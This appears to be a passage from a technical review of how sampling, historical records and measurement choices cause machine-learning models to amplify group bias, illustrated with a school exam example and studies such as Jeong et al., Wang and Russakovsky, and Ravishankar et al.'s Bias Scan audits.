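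Gaps in accuracy and AUC were among the steadiest measures. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the good outcome above a random person with the bad one. Both gaps barely changed even when one group was extremely rare, whereas gaps in particular kinds of error changed a lot. Zhioua and colleagues therefore recommend accuracy and AUC for small or unbalanced data. But a measure can be steady because it misses a change. For example, accuracy stays the same if a model makes ten more mistakes of one kind about a group and ten fewer of the other.

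### The racial mix of school records

Something very similar happened in a study of American schools. In *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, Jeong, Wu and colleagues (2022) predicted whether students would finish in the top half in ninth-grade mathematics. They used one dataset of about 3,000 students at ten private middle schools and another of more than 20,000 students at 940 high schools across the country. Race was not an input, but inputs such as first language and family income partly revealed it.

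With the high school data as collected, a random forest was right for 75% of white and Asian students and 75% of Black, Hispanic and Native American students. By the measure of accuracy there was no gap at all. But the mistakes were of different kinds:

| High school data | White and Asian students | Black, Hispanic and Native American students |
|---|---|---|
| Actually in the top half | 57% | 38% |
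| Predicted to be in the top half | 58% | 35% |
| Bottom-half students predicted to do well (false positives) | 30% | 18% |
| Top-half students predicted to do badly (false negatives) | 21% | 37% |

If a school used these predictions to fill an advanced class, it would turn away more than a third of the strong Black, Hispanic and Native American students and about a fifth of the strong white and Asian ones.

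Jeong and colleagues then varied the combined share of Black, Hispanic and Native American students in the training data from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10%. They kept the total number of records fixed, so any effect had to come from the mix. As expected, each group's accuracy was slightly higher when the group made up more of the records, but it changed by no more than 5 points over the entire range.

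The false positive and false negative rates changed much more. As the share of Black, Hispanic and Native American students rose, the false positive rate in the high school data fell from about 40% to 10%, and the false negative rate rose from about 20% to 50%. The middle school data showed the same pattern over a narrower range. The rates moved in the same direction for both groups, so a larger share for the disadvantaged group made the model less likely to predict success for all students, including strong students in that group.

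The mix had this effect because it changed the overall success rate in the training data. Let b be the share of training students who are in the top half. If the model becomes slightly more generous, it gains correct predictions in proportion to b times the rise in the true positive rate (the share of strong students it recognises). It loses them in proportion to 1 − b times the rise in the false positive rate. Accuracy is highest where the two balance, which is where

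rise in true positive rate / rise in false positive rate = (1 − b) / b

With only white and Asian students in the training data, b is 0.57 and the right-hand side is 0.75. With none of them, b is 0.38 and the right-hand side is 1.63. The true positive rate then has to rise more than twice as fast, relative to the false positive rate, before giving more students a positive prediction improves accuracy. When Jeong and colleagues plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all possible cutoffs, the curves for the eleven mixes almost coincided. The models ranked students in nearly the same way, and the mix mainly determined which cutoff they used.

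The false negative rates and the differences between the groups' error rates tended to be smallest when the training data contained only white and Asian students, so Jeong and colleagues call this the fairest mix by those criteria. But a school could get much the same result by keeping all its records, including those of Black students, and lowering the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff isn't an option if places are limited, though.

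No mix of groups in the training data closed the gaps. Jeong and colleagues also tried removing weaker Black, Hispanic and Native American students from the data until success rates were equal across groups, which is outcome-dependent selection in those three groups' favour. This cut the difference in predicted success rates from 23 to 11 points, but false positive rates still differed by 10 points and false negative rates by 11.

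Much of the contrast with Zhioua and colleagues probably comes from whether the models had group membership as an input. Their models' inputs included sex, so more records of women made it easier to learn women's lower success rate and apply it to women alone. A model without that input can't do this directly, so more records from the less successful group lower its predictions for everyone.

### Adding more of the same group

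Collecting more records from a small group, which is the usual advice, can enlarge the gap. Zhioua and colleagues tested this with the Dutch census. They kept 100 men in the training data and raised the number of women from 2 to 100, with 50 random samples at each size. As the data became more balanced, the gap grew on every measure except AUC. The same happened when they kept 100 women and added men. The gap shrank only when all the added women had the good outcome.

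They attribute the gap's growth to the increasing influence of sex on the predictions. This can't be the full explanation, because the influence of sex also increased when they added only successful women, yet the gap shrank. The gap also depends on what the model learns about each sex. It learned the existing difference between the sexes from random records of women, and a smaller difference from the records of successful women.

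Zhioua and colleagues prefer balancing the outcomes to adding random members of a group. This is reasonable if good outcomes are missing from the records or if the recorded difference is unjust. But if the records are complete and the school only wants accurate predictions, adding extra passes for B will make the model predict too many passes in B. The choice depends on whether the recorded gap is a distortion, a judgement discussed in the first section.

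Extra images of one group did narrow the gaps in Bell and Sagun's experiment with faces. The two results are compatible because every racial group in that experiment had the same mix of ages. The extra images therefore couldn't teach the model that one group had worse outcomes, only what that group's faces look like at different ages. Zhioua and colleagues make a similar distinction between tasks such as face recognition, where group differences in appearance are relevant, and tasks such as lending, where new records repeat an unfair link between group and outcome.

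### Copies and synthetic records

When no more records exist, engineers often copy the ones they have, which is called *oversampling*. If the school copies all of B's files equally often, neither B's pass rate nor the noise in it changes. With 25 surviving files, there is a 31% chance that fails outnumber passes, even if the school copies each file 80 times. Copying helps only by making B count for more in a shared model, which can be useful if B needs a different rule and the model can learn it. If the model ignores group membership, the copies may simply shift its cutoff for everyone, as the change in racial mix did.

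Another method is to create synthetic records. SMOTE, the best-known technique, takes two similar real cases and creates a new one at a point between them. Most research on it concerns rare outcomes, such as a surgical complication that affects one patient in fifty. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, tested 91 such methods with three kinds of model and compared each method with three simple alternatives: leaving the data alone, giving rare cases more weight, and adjusting the cutoff. The median gain over the best of these alternatives was below 0.01 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many rare cases a model finds with how often the cases it flags are correct. The synthetic records made the predicted probabilities less reliable 77% to 93% of the time.

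Changing a group's share of the data distorts predicted probabilities in the same way as selective sampling. If 2% of patients have the complication, raising their share of the data to half multiplies the odds by 49, so a patient with a true chance of 2% appears to have a chance of 50%. Giving rare cases more weight causes the same shift, and a simple correction removes it. Hassanat and colleagues prove that synthetic records add a further distortion, which this kind of correction cannot remove, unless the records follow exactly the same distribution as real cases.

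Hassanat and colleagues also show why engineers may not have noticed this. Engineers usually check a synthetic record by finding the closest real record and seeing whether it is a rare case. That record is often one of the two that SMOTE used to make the synthetic one, so synthetic records tend to pass. Hassanat and colleagues instead generated records from half of the data and checked them against the other half. On a diabetes dataset, 30 of the 91 methods passed the usual check, but none passed the new one. A synthetic patient can fail and still be realistic, though, since real patients with the rare outcome fail at about the same rate because many of them resemble healthy patients.

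These experiments balance outcomes, so they don't directly test what happens when a school adds synthetic students to a small group. The odds of passing within the group needn't change if the synthetic students pass at the group's existing rate, but they will rise if the school adds only students who pass. Either way, the synthetic records are generated entirely from the existing ones, so if a group has 25 unrepresentative records, the synthetic ones will be unrepresentative too.

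### Adding older records

A school can also enlarge its dataset by adding older records. Suppose 100 students from B take the exam each year. B's pass rate has been 55% for the past five years, but it was 45% before that because the teaching was worse. Using one year of records is risky because fails will outnumber passes by chance about one time in seven. Five years give 275 passes among 500 students, and the crude model will usually make the right prediction. Adding the ten years before that gives 725 passes among 1,500 students, or 48.3%. The model now predicts a fail for everyone in B, and its accuracy for next year's B students falls from 55% to 45%. If A's pass rate has stayed at 60%, the accuracy gap grows from 5 to 15 points, even though B's share of the data hasn't changed.

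Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with simulations and real records in *When the Past Misleads*. They distinguish *covariate shift*, a change in the kinds of people in the data, from *concept shift*, a change in how features relate to outcomes. For example, an increase in part-time students would be covariate shift, but it would be concept shift if part-time students became more likely to finish their courses than similar students used to be.

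The simulations covered 50 periods with 5,000 people in each. They trained a simple model on more and more past periods and used it to make predictions for the most recent one. When nothing changed over time, extra data helped a little and then made no difference. Covariate shift alone did no noticeable harm. With concept shift, performance held steady at first, then declined as older periods were added.

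They then let the relationship between features and outcomes change for one group only. Training the model on more historical data widened the gap in AUC between the groups. AUC fell for the group whose relationship had changed. It rose for the other group because the added data moved the shared rule closer to the one that had always been right for that group.

The real records covered 1,307,789 students who started at 23 community colleges in a southern American state between 2010 and 2021. Yao and colleagues trained models to predict which students would return for a second year. They always tested on students who started in 2021, and extended the training data backwards from 2020 one year at a time. Adding older records improved performance steadily but modestly at some colleges and made almost no difference at others. At the rest, performance rose at first and then fell as the oldest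 records were added.

Concept shift is a plausible cause of the decline, but the evidence is mixed. Across all colleges and training periods together, neither kind of shift had a statistically significant link with performance. Yao and colleagues found a clear negative link with concept shift only after they divided the training sets into thirds by size, and only in the largest third. They suggest that noise hides the effect in smaller sets. That is possible, but a result that emerges after splitting the data is weaker evidence than one that researchers set out to test.

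Yao and colleagues compared four groups of students, defined by sex and by whether they belonged to an underrepresented minority. The gap between the highest and lowest AUC was larger where concept shift differed more between these groups. A difference of 0.01 in the study's measure of concept shift went with an AUC gap about 0.006 larger. Differences in covariate shift had no detectable link with the gap. No group did worst at every college.

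Small group sizes could explain part of this association. Yao and colleagues had to estimate concept shift by comparing students with similar features, and both that estimate and the AUC are noisier for a small group. This noise would tend to increase the differences between groups on both measures. The simulations don't have this weakness because the researchers knew exactly how much each group's outcomes had changed, but they also chose the size of that change.

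## How amplification is measured, and against what baseline

The experiments so far have measured gaps in selection rates, accuracy, AUC and false positives against different baselines, so two researchers can study the same model and disagree about whether it amplified bias. The four-case school is a simple example of how this happens.

### One school on five scales

If a historical gap and a loss of records acted separately, the gap with both would equal the sum of the gaps with each alone. Any difference from that sum is an *interaction*.

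| Gap between A and B | History alone | Sampling alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate in the sample (points) | 5.0 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Log odds of passing in the sample | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Squared error of the predicted chances | 0.0075 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0126 |
| Accuracy (points) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Selection rate (points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The effects of history and sampling add exactly on the log-odds scale, because selection multiplies B's odds by 0.75 whatever they were before, and taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. The effects on pass rates also nearly add, but only because the rates are close to 50%, where they change almost linearly with the log odds. In a school where 95% of A and 90% of B would pass, with the same loss of records, the gap would be 5.0 points from history alone, 1.6 from sampling alone and 7.9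 from both, well above the sum of 6.6.

Ratios are no more reliable, because the result depends on whether one counts passes or fails. With both distortions, A's pass rate in the sample is 1.25 times B's, slightly more than the 1.24 that comes from multiplying the two separate effects, which is a little amplification. In the same files, B's fail rate is 1.30 times A's, slightly less than the corresponding 1.32, which is a little of the opposite.

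The large interactions appear only in the last two rows, which are calculated after a cutoff turns each predicted probability into a yes or no. The interaction almost disappears in the third row, which is calculated from the probabilities themselves, so the cutoff creates nearly all of it.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, separate the cutoff's contribution to a gap from the rest. In their example, a company has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones. A model that predicts the more likely outcome rejects every woman and accepts every man. Of the resulting 100-point gap, 2 points come from the past decisions and 98 from the cutoff. Splitting the gap the same way for the school with both distortions gives 12.2 points from the predicted chances and 87.8 from the cutoff. With history alone, the cutoff contributes −5 points, which removes the gap. Plecko and Bareinboim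 call this bias amelioration.

Their method treats the gap in predicted chances as a real-world gap. This is valid under their assumptions, but in the school, 7.2 of the 12.2 points come from missing files.

Log odds are the best scale for measuring what sampling did to the data, because the result doesn't depend on where the group started. But when a school fills places using yes-or-no predictions, the last two rows show the effect on its students, and an analysis in log odds alone would miss most of the harm.

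### The 2017 score

The best-known measure of amplification comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained models to label photographs with an activity or with objects, and also with the gender of the person shown. For each label, they calculated what share of the photographs showed a woman or a man. In the training data for "cooking", about two thirds showed a woman. Among the photographs that the model labelled "cooking", 84% did, according to the model. The score is

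average over labels of (group's share in the predictions − group's share in the training data)

and it counts a group only if its share in the training data is above an equal share, which is one half for two genders.

The mean amplification score on new photographs was 0.050 for 212 activities and 0.036 for 66 kinds of object. For labels that already leaned at least 70% towards one gender, it was higher, at 0.072 for activities and 0.081 for objects. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. Zhao and colleagues devised a correction that adjusts the predictions as a set, so that each label's gender ratio stays close to its ratio in the training data. On another set of photographs, this cut the score for objects from 0.040 to 0.021 with almost no loss of accuracy.

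The models are long out of date, but comparing predictions with training data became standard. The comparison is fair only if the new photographs resemble the training photographs, as Zhao and colleagues assume they do.

### A directional measure

Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found in *Directional Bias Amplification* that the 2017 score can have the wrong sign. The table applies the numbers from one of their examples to a school where B is the larger group.

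| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 | 90 |
| Students who pass | 20 | 30 |
| Students the model predicts will pass | 30 | 0 |

The pass rate is 67% in A and 33% in B, and the model widens this gap by predicting that everyone in A passes and no one in B does. The 2017 score starts from B's share of the passes, which is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Because this is above one half, passing counts as biased towards B, even though B has more passes only because it is the larger group. B's share of the predicted passes is zero, so the score is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which wrongly indicates a large reduction in bias.

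Wang and Russakovsky instead start from each group's own rate:

change = share of the group predicted to pass − share of the group that passes

The change for a group keeps its sign if the group passes more often than students overall, and otherwise its sign is reversed. The measure is the average of these signed changes over groups and outcomes. In A the change is 1 − 0.667 = +0.333. In B it is 0 − 0.333 = −0.333, which becomes +0.333 when the sign is reversed. The average is 0.333, which is positive, so the model amplified the bias. With two groups and one yes-or-no outcome, the measure always equals half the change in the gap between the groups. Here the gap grew from 33 to 100 points, and half of that increase is about 33 points, or 0.333.

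The 2017 score also leaves out changes in the group with the lower share. Suppose groups A and B each have 50 students, and 40 pass in A and 10 in B. One model is right about everyone in A and predicts a fail for everyone in B. Another is right about everyone in B and predicts a pass for everyone in A. Both models widen the gap in pass rates from 60 to 80 percentage points, yet the 2017 score is 0.200 for the first and 0.033 for the second. The directional measure is 0.1 for both.

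The new measure is called directional because it separates two kinds of mistake. Men made up 70% of the people shown with keyboards in the photographs, but 83% in the model's predictions. The model could have produced this increase by predicting too many keyboards in photographs of men, or by predicting too many men in photographs of keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that it predicted too few keyboards in photographs of men, but too many men in photographs of keyboards. They suggest that most systems have no good reason to predict gender at all, and dropping that prediction removes the second kind of mistake. A school that already knows its students' groups only has to worry about the first kind, in which a student's group skews the predicted outcome.

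They also reexamined the 2017 result for objects. The model had labelled 75.6% of people as men, although the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the cutoff for "man" so that the totals matched, the 2017 score fell from 0.040 to 0.001. This was a bigger improvement than the original correction achieved, so much of the 2017 result came from a badly placed cutoff.

A model can score low on either measure and still be unfair. A model that copies a biased record exactly has an amplification of zero. For COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification at nearly every cutoff, but a large racial difference in false positives at every realistic cutoff.

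### Measures for balanced data, captions and small errors

Both measures are always zero if the training data are balanced, because there is no recorded association to amplify. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, explain why a value of zero can be wrong. Suppose half of the cooking photographs show women, but the women often wear hairnets, the men don't, and nobody has labelled the hairnets. A model can still learn to connect hairnets, cooking and women.

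Their measure depends on how well a second, simple model can predict the outcome from the group. Let D be its success with the recorded outcomes and M its success with the original model's predictions. Then

amplification = (M − D) / (M + D)

which lies between −1 and 1. They first add random errors to the recorded outcomes until those are as inaccurate as the predictions. On balanced photographs, the two older measures were zero for all nine image models tested, while the new one ranked the models in the same order as a separate estimate of how strongly gender influenced their predictions.

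Dividing by M + D makes the measure relative. Tokas and colleagues consider this an advantage because adding bias to clean data seems worse than adding the same amount to very biased data. But if D is zero, even a slight bias in the model gives the maximum score of 1. Bell and Sagun's amplification factor has a similar weakness when the baseline gap is small.

Tokas and colleagues also describe a case where their measure fits badly. If 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women get a job, the hiring rates are equal. The data are then unbiased by the directional measure but biased by theirs, because the four counts differ. They recommend the directional measure for hiring data, and the same reasoning applies to exam results.

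Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, extend the approach to image captions, where bias can lie in the wording. They chose human-written captions in which men and women appeared equally often with a bed, a frisbee or an umbrella, but with different verbs. Men might more often be "lying" on the bed, for example, and women "sitting". Measures that count only people and objects showed no bias. The bias component of their new measure rose from 0.64 to 0.89 as the imbalance in verbs grew from 30:20 to 45:5.

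In the study of English learners' science answers, Wang and colleagues subtract the gap in human scores from the model's gap. The result is twice the directional measure. They also report the gap in mean scores, and the two measures can give conflicting results. On one question, after they added real top-scoring answers by English learners, the model slightly narrowed the gap in mean scores but slightly widened the gap in top scores. Both changes were well within the variation between training runs.

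The baseline can also allow for ordinary mistakes. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) compares each model with an equally accurate one whose errors are random. Random errors shrink the gap between groups. In the first section's example, 60% of A and 50% of B passed, and the model was 80% accurate. Flipping 20% of the true results at random would give pass rates of 56% and 50%, a gap of 6 points instead of 10. The model's selection-rate gap was 24 points, so it amplified the gap by 14 points compared with the records and by 18 compared with the random-error baseline.

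As a model's errors become rare, the ratio of two groups' error rates becomes unstable. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) instead proposes a measure based on the number of records a statistical test needs to detect a difference. A standard test needs about 200 people per group to tell an error rate of 20% from one of 10%, but about 2,300 to tell 2% from 1%, although the ratio is the same. Because the result depends on the chosen test and its settings, the measure is meant for ranking algorithms and not as an absolute figure.

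### Four baselines

For the school with both distortions, the selection-rate gap is 100 points. The amount of amplification depends on what that number is compared with.

| Baseline | Gap in the baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates in the population | 5.0 points | 95.0 points |
| Pass rates in the training sample | 12.2 points | 87.8 points |
| Predictions of separate models for A and B | 100 points | 0 points |
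| Predictions of the same model trained on complete records | 0 points | 100 points |

Amplification measured against the population baseline includes every effect that came after the historical bias, including those of the lost records and the cutoff. Amplification measured against the training-sample baseline excludes the effect of the lost records, because it is already in the sample's 12.2-point gap. If the school used predicted chances instead of yes-or-no predictions, the model's gap would also be 12.2 points, and this baseline would show no amplification even though sampling had more than doubled the original gap. Zhao and colleagues, Wang and Russakovsky, and the study of English learners all compare predictions with recorded data in this way, so their measures cannot detect what sampling did before training began.

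Bell and Sagun's baseline, which uses a separate model for each group, isolates the effect of training on both groups together. The school's crude model already handles each group on its own, so the measured amplification is zero. The damaged files affect both sides of this comparison and cancel out. Only the last baseline isolates the effect of sampling, because the history, the algorithm and the cutoff are the same on both sides. The accuracy gap is 15 points with separate models and 5 points with the last baseline, so amplification is zero by the first measure and 10 points by the second.

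If one researcher blames the algorithm and another blames the sample, both may be right about the same model, because each has chosen the baseline that can reveal the cause they suspect.

The population baseline also requires a choice of population. Wang and Russakovsky asked a language model to fill in pronouns and occupations in sentences, then compared the same answers with three baselines. The bias in the model's pronouns was 0.137 higher than if "he" and "she" were equally common and 0.037 higher than in Wikipedia, but there was no amplification compared with American labour statistics.

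Even the training-sample baseline can be wrong if it uses the wrong part of the sample. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) examines Stable Diffusion, which appeared to exaggerate the link between gender and occupation. Many training captions stated the person's gender, but the test prompts didn't. The model did not amplify the bias when compared only with training captions that left gender out.

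### Test data from the same source

Even with a well-chosen baseline, the choice of test data can make the comparison misleading. For example, the school might train one model on its damaged files and another on complete records, then test both on damaged files from B.

| Training records | Prediction for B | Accuracy in the damaged files | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | fail | 52.2% | 45% |
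| Complete | pass | 47.8% | 55% |

A test drawn from the damaged files ranks the models in the wrong order. It also roughly halves the measured accuracy gap for the model trained on those files, from 15 points to 7.8. Training selects the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the damaged files, and the test counts predictions that match the damage as correct.

More test data of the same kind would only make the school more confident in the wrong accuracy. With 1,725 surviving records from B, the usual 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from 49.8% to 54.5%, which doesn't include the true 45%. If the school knew it had lost a quarter of B's passes, it could give the surviving ones more weight, as Diana and Tolbert do with training data, and the test would show the correct 45%.

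Biased labels cause a similar problem. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, point out that fairness methods usually seem to reduce accuracy because researchers test them on labels as biased as the training labels. To avoid this, they use data on 856 pupils, training on people's guesses about how the pupils would do and testing on how they actually did. Datasets with both kinds of label are rare and usually small, and the actual results may still reflect historical bias.

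### How small groups distort a measured gap

Trusted test data can still mislead if they include few members of a group. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2025), in *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?*, simulated models that make mistakes at the same rate in a small group and a large one, so any measured gap between the groups was due to chance. They repeated each simulation 100 times and recorded the range of the middle 90% of results.

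In one set of simulations, 10% of predictions were wrong and 30% of people had the outcome the model was meant to detect. The gap in false positive rates ranged from about −11 to +19 percentage points when the small group had 10 people, and from about −2 to +3 when it had 500. Changing the error rate or the share of positive cases made little difference.

The gap in false negative rates could be far worse, ranging from −12 to +90 points for a group of 10 people with 5% positive cases. Such a group often contains only one positive case, so its false negative rate is either zero or 100%.

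*Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026), the later journal version, adds AUC. For a group of 10 with 10% positive cases, the AUC gap ranged from −0.56 to +0.40 when the overall AUC was 0.6, and from −0.34 to +0.12 when it was 0.9. Zhioua and colleagues advise using AUC for small or unbalanced data, but they made the training data small and kept the test data large. AUC may be steady when a model is trained on few examples and still be very noisy when it is tested on few people.

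Audits that report only the size of a gap, without its direction, will also show a gap on average when none exists. For example, if a model is 80% accurate for both groups and the test includes 25 people from B and a very large number from A, the measured accuracy gap will average about 6 points.

Choi and colleagues also used a simple model to predict who would graduate, based on the records of 3,630 students. Its false positive rate, the share of dropouts it wrongly predicted would graduate, was 67.9% for women and 61.6% for men. Because the test set contained only about 210 dropouts of each sex, the 95% interval for this 6.3-point gap is wide, from −2.8 to +15.3 points. The data are therefore consistent with either no gap or a large one.

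They recommend two ways of calculating intervals. For a difference between two rates, such as false positive rates, they use Newcombe's hybrid score method, which combines a separate interval for each group and works fairly well in small samples. For AUC they use *bootstrapping*. They draw thousands of new samples from the existing records, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the gap in each. The AUC gap was 0.032, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.069. They appear to have resampled all the students, including those used for training. An interval based only on the test students would probably be almost twice as wide.

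Choi and colleagues suggest bootstrapping when a school can't collect more records. Bootstrapping can't do much for the smallest groups. If a group has one positive case, every new sample contains either copies of that case or no positive cases. They also advise using at least two measures, and reporting how large a gap might be instead of declaring a model biased or unbiased. They note that a *p*-value is easy to misread, because a real gap can be "non-significant" when the group is small.

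Measured bias amplification can vary between training runs of the same kind of network. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of image network five times each and could not tell which amplified bias most, because the results for the three kinds overlapped. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 gave a fairness result without error bars.

### A design that isolates amplification

An experiment can separate the causes by building all four versions of the school: with and without the historical gap, and with and without the selective loss of records. The interaction is then

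gap with both − gap with history only − gap with sampling only + gap with neither

In the four-case school, the interaction for accuracy is 15 − 5 − 0 + 0 = 10 points. The experimenter should calculate it on at least two scales, such as log odds in the sample and accuracy in the predictions, to see whether it arises in the data or at the cutoff.

A fifth version should remove 275 of B's records at random, the same number as the passes missing from the school with both distortions. If this did the same damage, the cause would be the smaller sample rather than the selection. Training a separate model for each group on the same files would show how much of the gap comes from joint training.

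Each version needs many repetitions, with new students and a new loss of records each time, because retraining the same model on the same files captures only part of the variation. Suppose the accuracy gap has a standard deviation of about 3 points across draws. An interaction calculated from one independent draw of each version has a standard error of 6 points, so a true value of 10 would be hard to distinguish from zero. With 100 draws of each version, the standard error falls to 0.6.

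Castelnovo and colleagues' 25 datasets come close to this design because they combine several histories with several data faults. For random undersampling and historical bias on one feature, their selection-rate gaps give an interaction of 11.2 − 12.6 − 0.7 + 0.1 = −2.0 points, a slight dampening. Each dataset was drawn only once, so this could easily be chance.

All the models should be tested on the same trusted data, with enough people from B to give a narrow confidence interval. The results should include each group's accuracy as well as the gap between them, because the gap can also grow when predictions for A improve.

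A real school with complete records for one year can run the sampling half of the experiment. It would set aside a random part of the records for testing, then train one model on all the remaining records and another on the same records with a quarter of B's passes deleted. Repeating this with different random deletions would show how such a loss affects the accuracy gap, given the school's actual history. Only a simulation can supply the versions without a historical gap, and its result will depend on how the simulated gap arose. For example, bias that lowers B's attendance gives a model different information from bias that lowers B's marks directly.

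## Can an audit detect the distortion and trace it to the sample?

An outside auditor usually arrives after the school has trained its model, when nobody can build the four versions of its data. She may have the model's predictions, some trusted test data and perhaps the training files. With trusted test data, she can often show that the model is wrong about some group. It is harder to show that the sample caused the errors, because lost records, clerical mistakes and outdated files can cause the same ones.

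### A search for the worst predictions

Ravishankar and colleagues analyse an audit that starts from sound data. They distort one subgroup's training records by multiplying the odds of a chosen outcome by Δ, then train a model on the altered data. The model predicts the chance of that outcome for each person in trusted test data. Bias Scan, an algorithm Zhang and Neill published in 2016, compares the predictions with the true outcomes and searches for the subgroup whose predictions are most clearly too high.

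In the school example, the outcome is failure. Losing a quarter of B's passing files multiplies the odds of failure in B's remaining files by 4/3, so Δ is 1/δ, where δ is the selection ratio. B's true failure rate is 45%, but a model trained on the remaining files predicts 52.2%.

For any one subgroup, Bias Scan compares two explanations of the test outcomes. Either the predictions are right, or the predicted odds for everyone in the subgroup should be multiplied by the same factor q, which is below 1. The score measures how much better the second explanation fits:

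score = the largest value, over q between 0 and 1, of Σ [y log q − log(1 − p + qp)]

The sum covers the people in the subgroup, p is a person's predicted chance of failing, and y is 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass. In the school, the best q will be close to 0.75, which turns the predicted 52.2% back into 45%.

A subgroup can be any choice of values for each feature, such as students in B with low or medium attendance. The number of possible subgroups is enormous, since a single feature with ten values already allows 1,023 choices. Bias Scan therefore starts from a random subgroup, finds the highest-scoring set of values for one feature while holding the others fixed, and then does the same for other features until no change raises the score. It repeats this search from many random starts because a single run can stop before reaching the highest-scoring subgroup. Because of a mathematical property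 of the score, the work in each step grows in proportion to the number of values a feature has, instead of doubling with every extra value.

### How large the distortion must be

Suppose the school has unlimited training data and a model that can learn any pattern in them. Ravishankar and colleagues prove that the expected score per test record from the distorted subgroup then approaches the average of

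log(Δp + 1 − p) − p log Δ

where p is now the true chance of the outcome. This is zero when Δ is 1 and rises as Δ grows. For group B it is log 1.15 − 0.45 log(4/3), or about 0.0103, and the total score grows in proportion to the number of B's records in the test data.

A high score can also arise by chance, because the search picks the most extreme of a great many subgroups. The auditor needs a threshold that a correct model will rarely exceed. If she accepts a false alarm with probability α, the threshold is

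h(α) = 0.202M + 0.523 Φ⁻¹(1 − α) √M

Here M is the number of distinct feature profiles (combinations of feature values) in the test data. Φ⁻¹(1 − α) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. It is 1.645 when α is 5%.

The two constants come from a worst case in which the model is right, but the subgroup includes every profile that happens to raise the score. Ravishankar and colleagues show that each profile then contributes at most 0.202 on average, with a standard deviation of at most 0.523. With many profiles, the total roughly follows a normal distribution, which gives the formula. Bias Scan isn't free to pick profiles one by one, so its real false alarm rate should be lower than α.

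With 100 profiles and α at 5%, the threshold is 20.2 + 8.6, or about 28.8. The next table gives the number of records from B at which the expected score reaches that level, if the failure rate is the same in every profile.

| Share of B's passes lost | Δ | Predicted failure rate in B | Expected score per record | Records from B needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.1 | 47.4% | 0.0011 | about 25,500 |
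| 25% | 1.33 | 52.2% | 0.0103 | about 2,800 |
| 50% | 2 | 62.1% | 0.0596 | about 480 |

At these sizes the expected score equals the threshold, so the auditor has about a 50% chance of detecting the distortion. She would need about 4,100 records for a 95% chance of detecting the loss of a quarter of the passes.

The audit needs 2,800 records mostly because it has to search for the affected group. An auditor who suspected group B from the start could test B alone, and would need only about 130 records for an even chance of detecting the distortion at the same false alarm rate. Describing students in more detail increases the number of records needed, and with 1,000 profiles the threshold rises to about 229 and the number of records to about 22,000.

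Ravishankar and colleagues also prove that, given enough test records, the audit will detect any Δ above 1, because the threshold depends on the number of profiles and not on the number of records. A real audit has a fixed test set, so they derive the smallest Δ it is guaranteed to detect. With 1,000 test records from B, that Δ is about 1.62, or a loss of 38% of the passes. The crude model's prediction for B flips after a loss of only 18%. A school could therefore lose enough records to reverse its predictions for a whole group without the audit being guaranteed to detect the loss. In practice, an auditor can get a lower threshold by generating many sets of test outcomes in which the predictions are correct and seeing how high the scores go by chance.

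The guarantee also assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly. A model trained on a few hundred files makes random errors, and strong regularization causes systematic ones. With enough test records, Bias Scan will detect these errors too.

### White women in the COMPAS data

Ravishankar and colleagues tested how the theory performs with limited data, using the public COMPAS records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained new models to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested within two years, based on gender, race, the seriousness of the charge, the number of earlier offences and whether the person was under 25. They did not use COMPAS's own risk predictions.

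They used 80% of the records for training and the rest for testing. In the training data, they resampled the records of either all women or only white women, making rearrested people Δ times as likely to be drawn as the others. They tried values of Δ from 1 to 10 and repeated each setting 100 times. To see whether Bias Scan found the right people, they divided the number of records in both the distorted group and the group it reported by the number in at least one of them.

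| Model | Distorted group | Score compared with theory | Overlap when Δ is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | all women | almost identical | about 1 |
| Random forest | all women | slightly higher | about 1 |
| Random forest | white women | higher | about 0.9 |
| Logistic regression | white women | much lower | about 0.4 |

The random forest's scores were probably too high because some profiles had few or no training records of people who avoided rearrest, which made its estimates for those profiles extreme.

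The last row is the most useful for an auditor. Logistic regression, in its basic form, adds up separate effects for being a woman and for being white. It couldn't represent a distortion that applied only to white women, so it raised the predicted risk somewhat for all women and all white people. The distortion became harder to detect, and some of it moved to people whose records were sound. An auditor who traced the model's errors back to the files would have checked the wrong ones. Adding a term for white women to the model made the scores match the theory again.

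### Police stops without a sound reference

The second experiment uses 760,489 stops that New York police made on suspicion of weapon possession between 2008 and 2012. No undistorted version of these data is known, so Ravishankar and colleagues built a substitute. They estimated the chance of finding a weapon in each stop from its location and 18 recorded circumstances, such as a suspicious bulge, and kept only stops where that chance was at least 10%. The kept stops were 4.8% of the total but accounted for 46% of the weapons. People who were neither Black nor Hispanic made up 23% of the kept stops, compared with 9% of all stops.

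In this experiment, a random forest learned to predict from borough, sex and age whether a stopped person was Black. The test data contained only the high-probability stops, while the training data also included between 0% and 100% of the low-probability ones. Whenever the training data included any low-probability stops, Bias Scan reported the same subgroup: people under 70 of both sexes in every borough except the Bronx. With all of them included, the odds that a stopped person in this subgroup was Black were 2.675 times as high as in the high-probability stops. The scores were consistently about 16% below the theoretical values.

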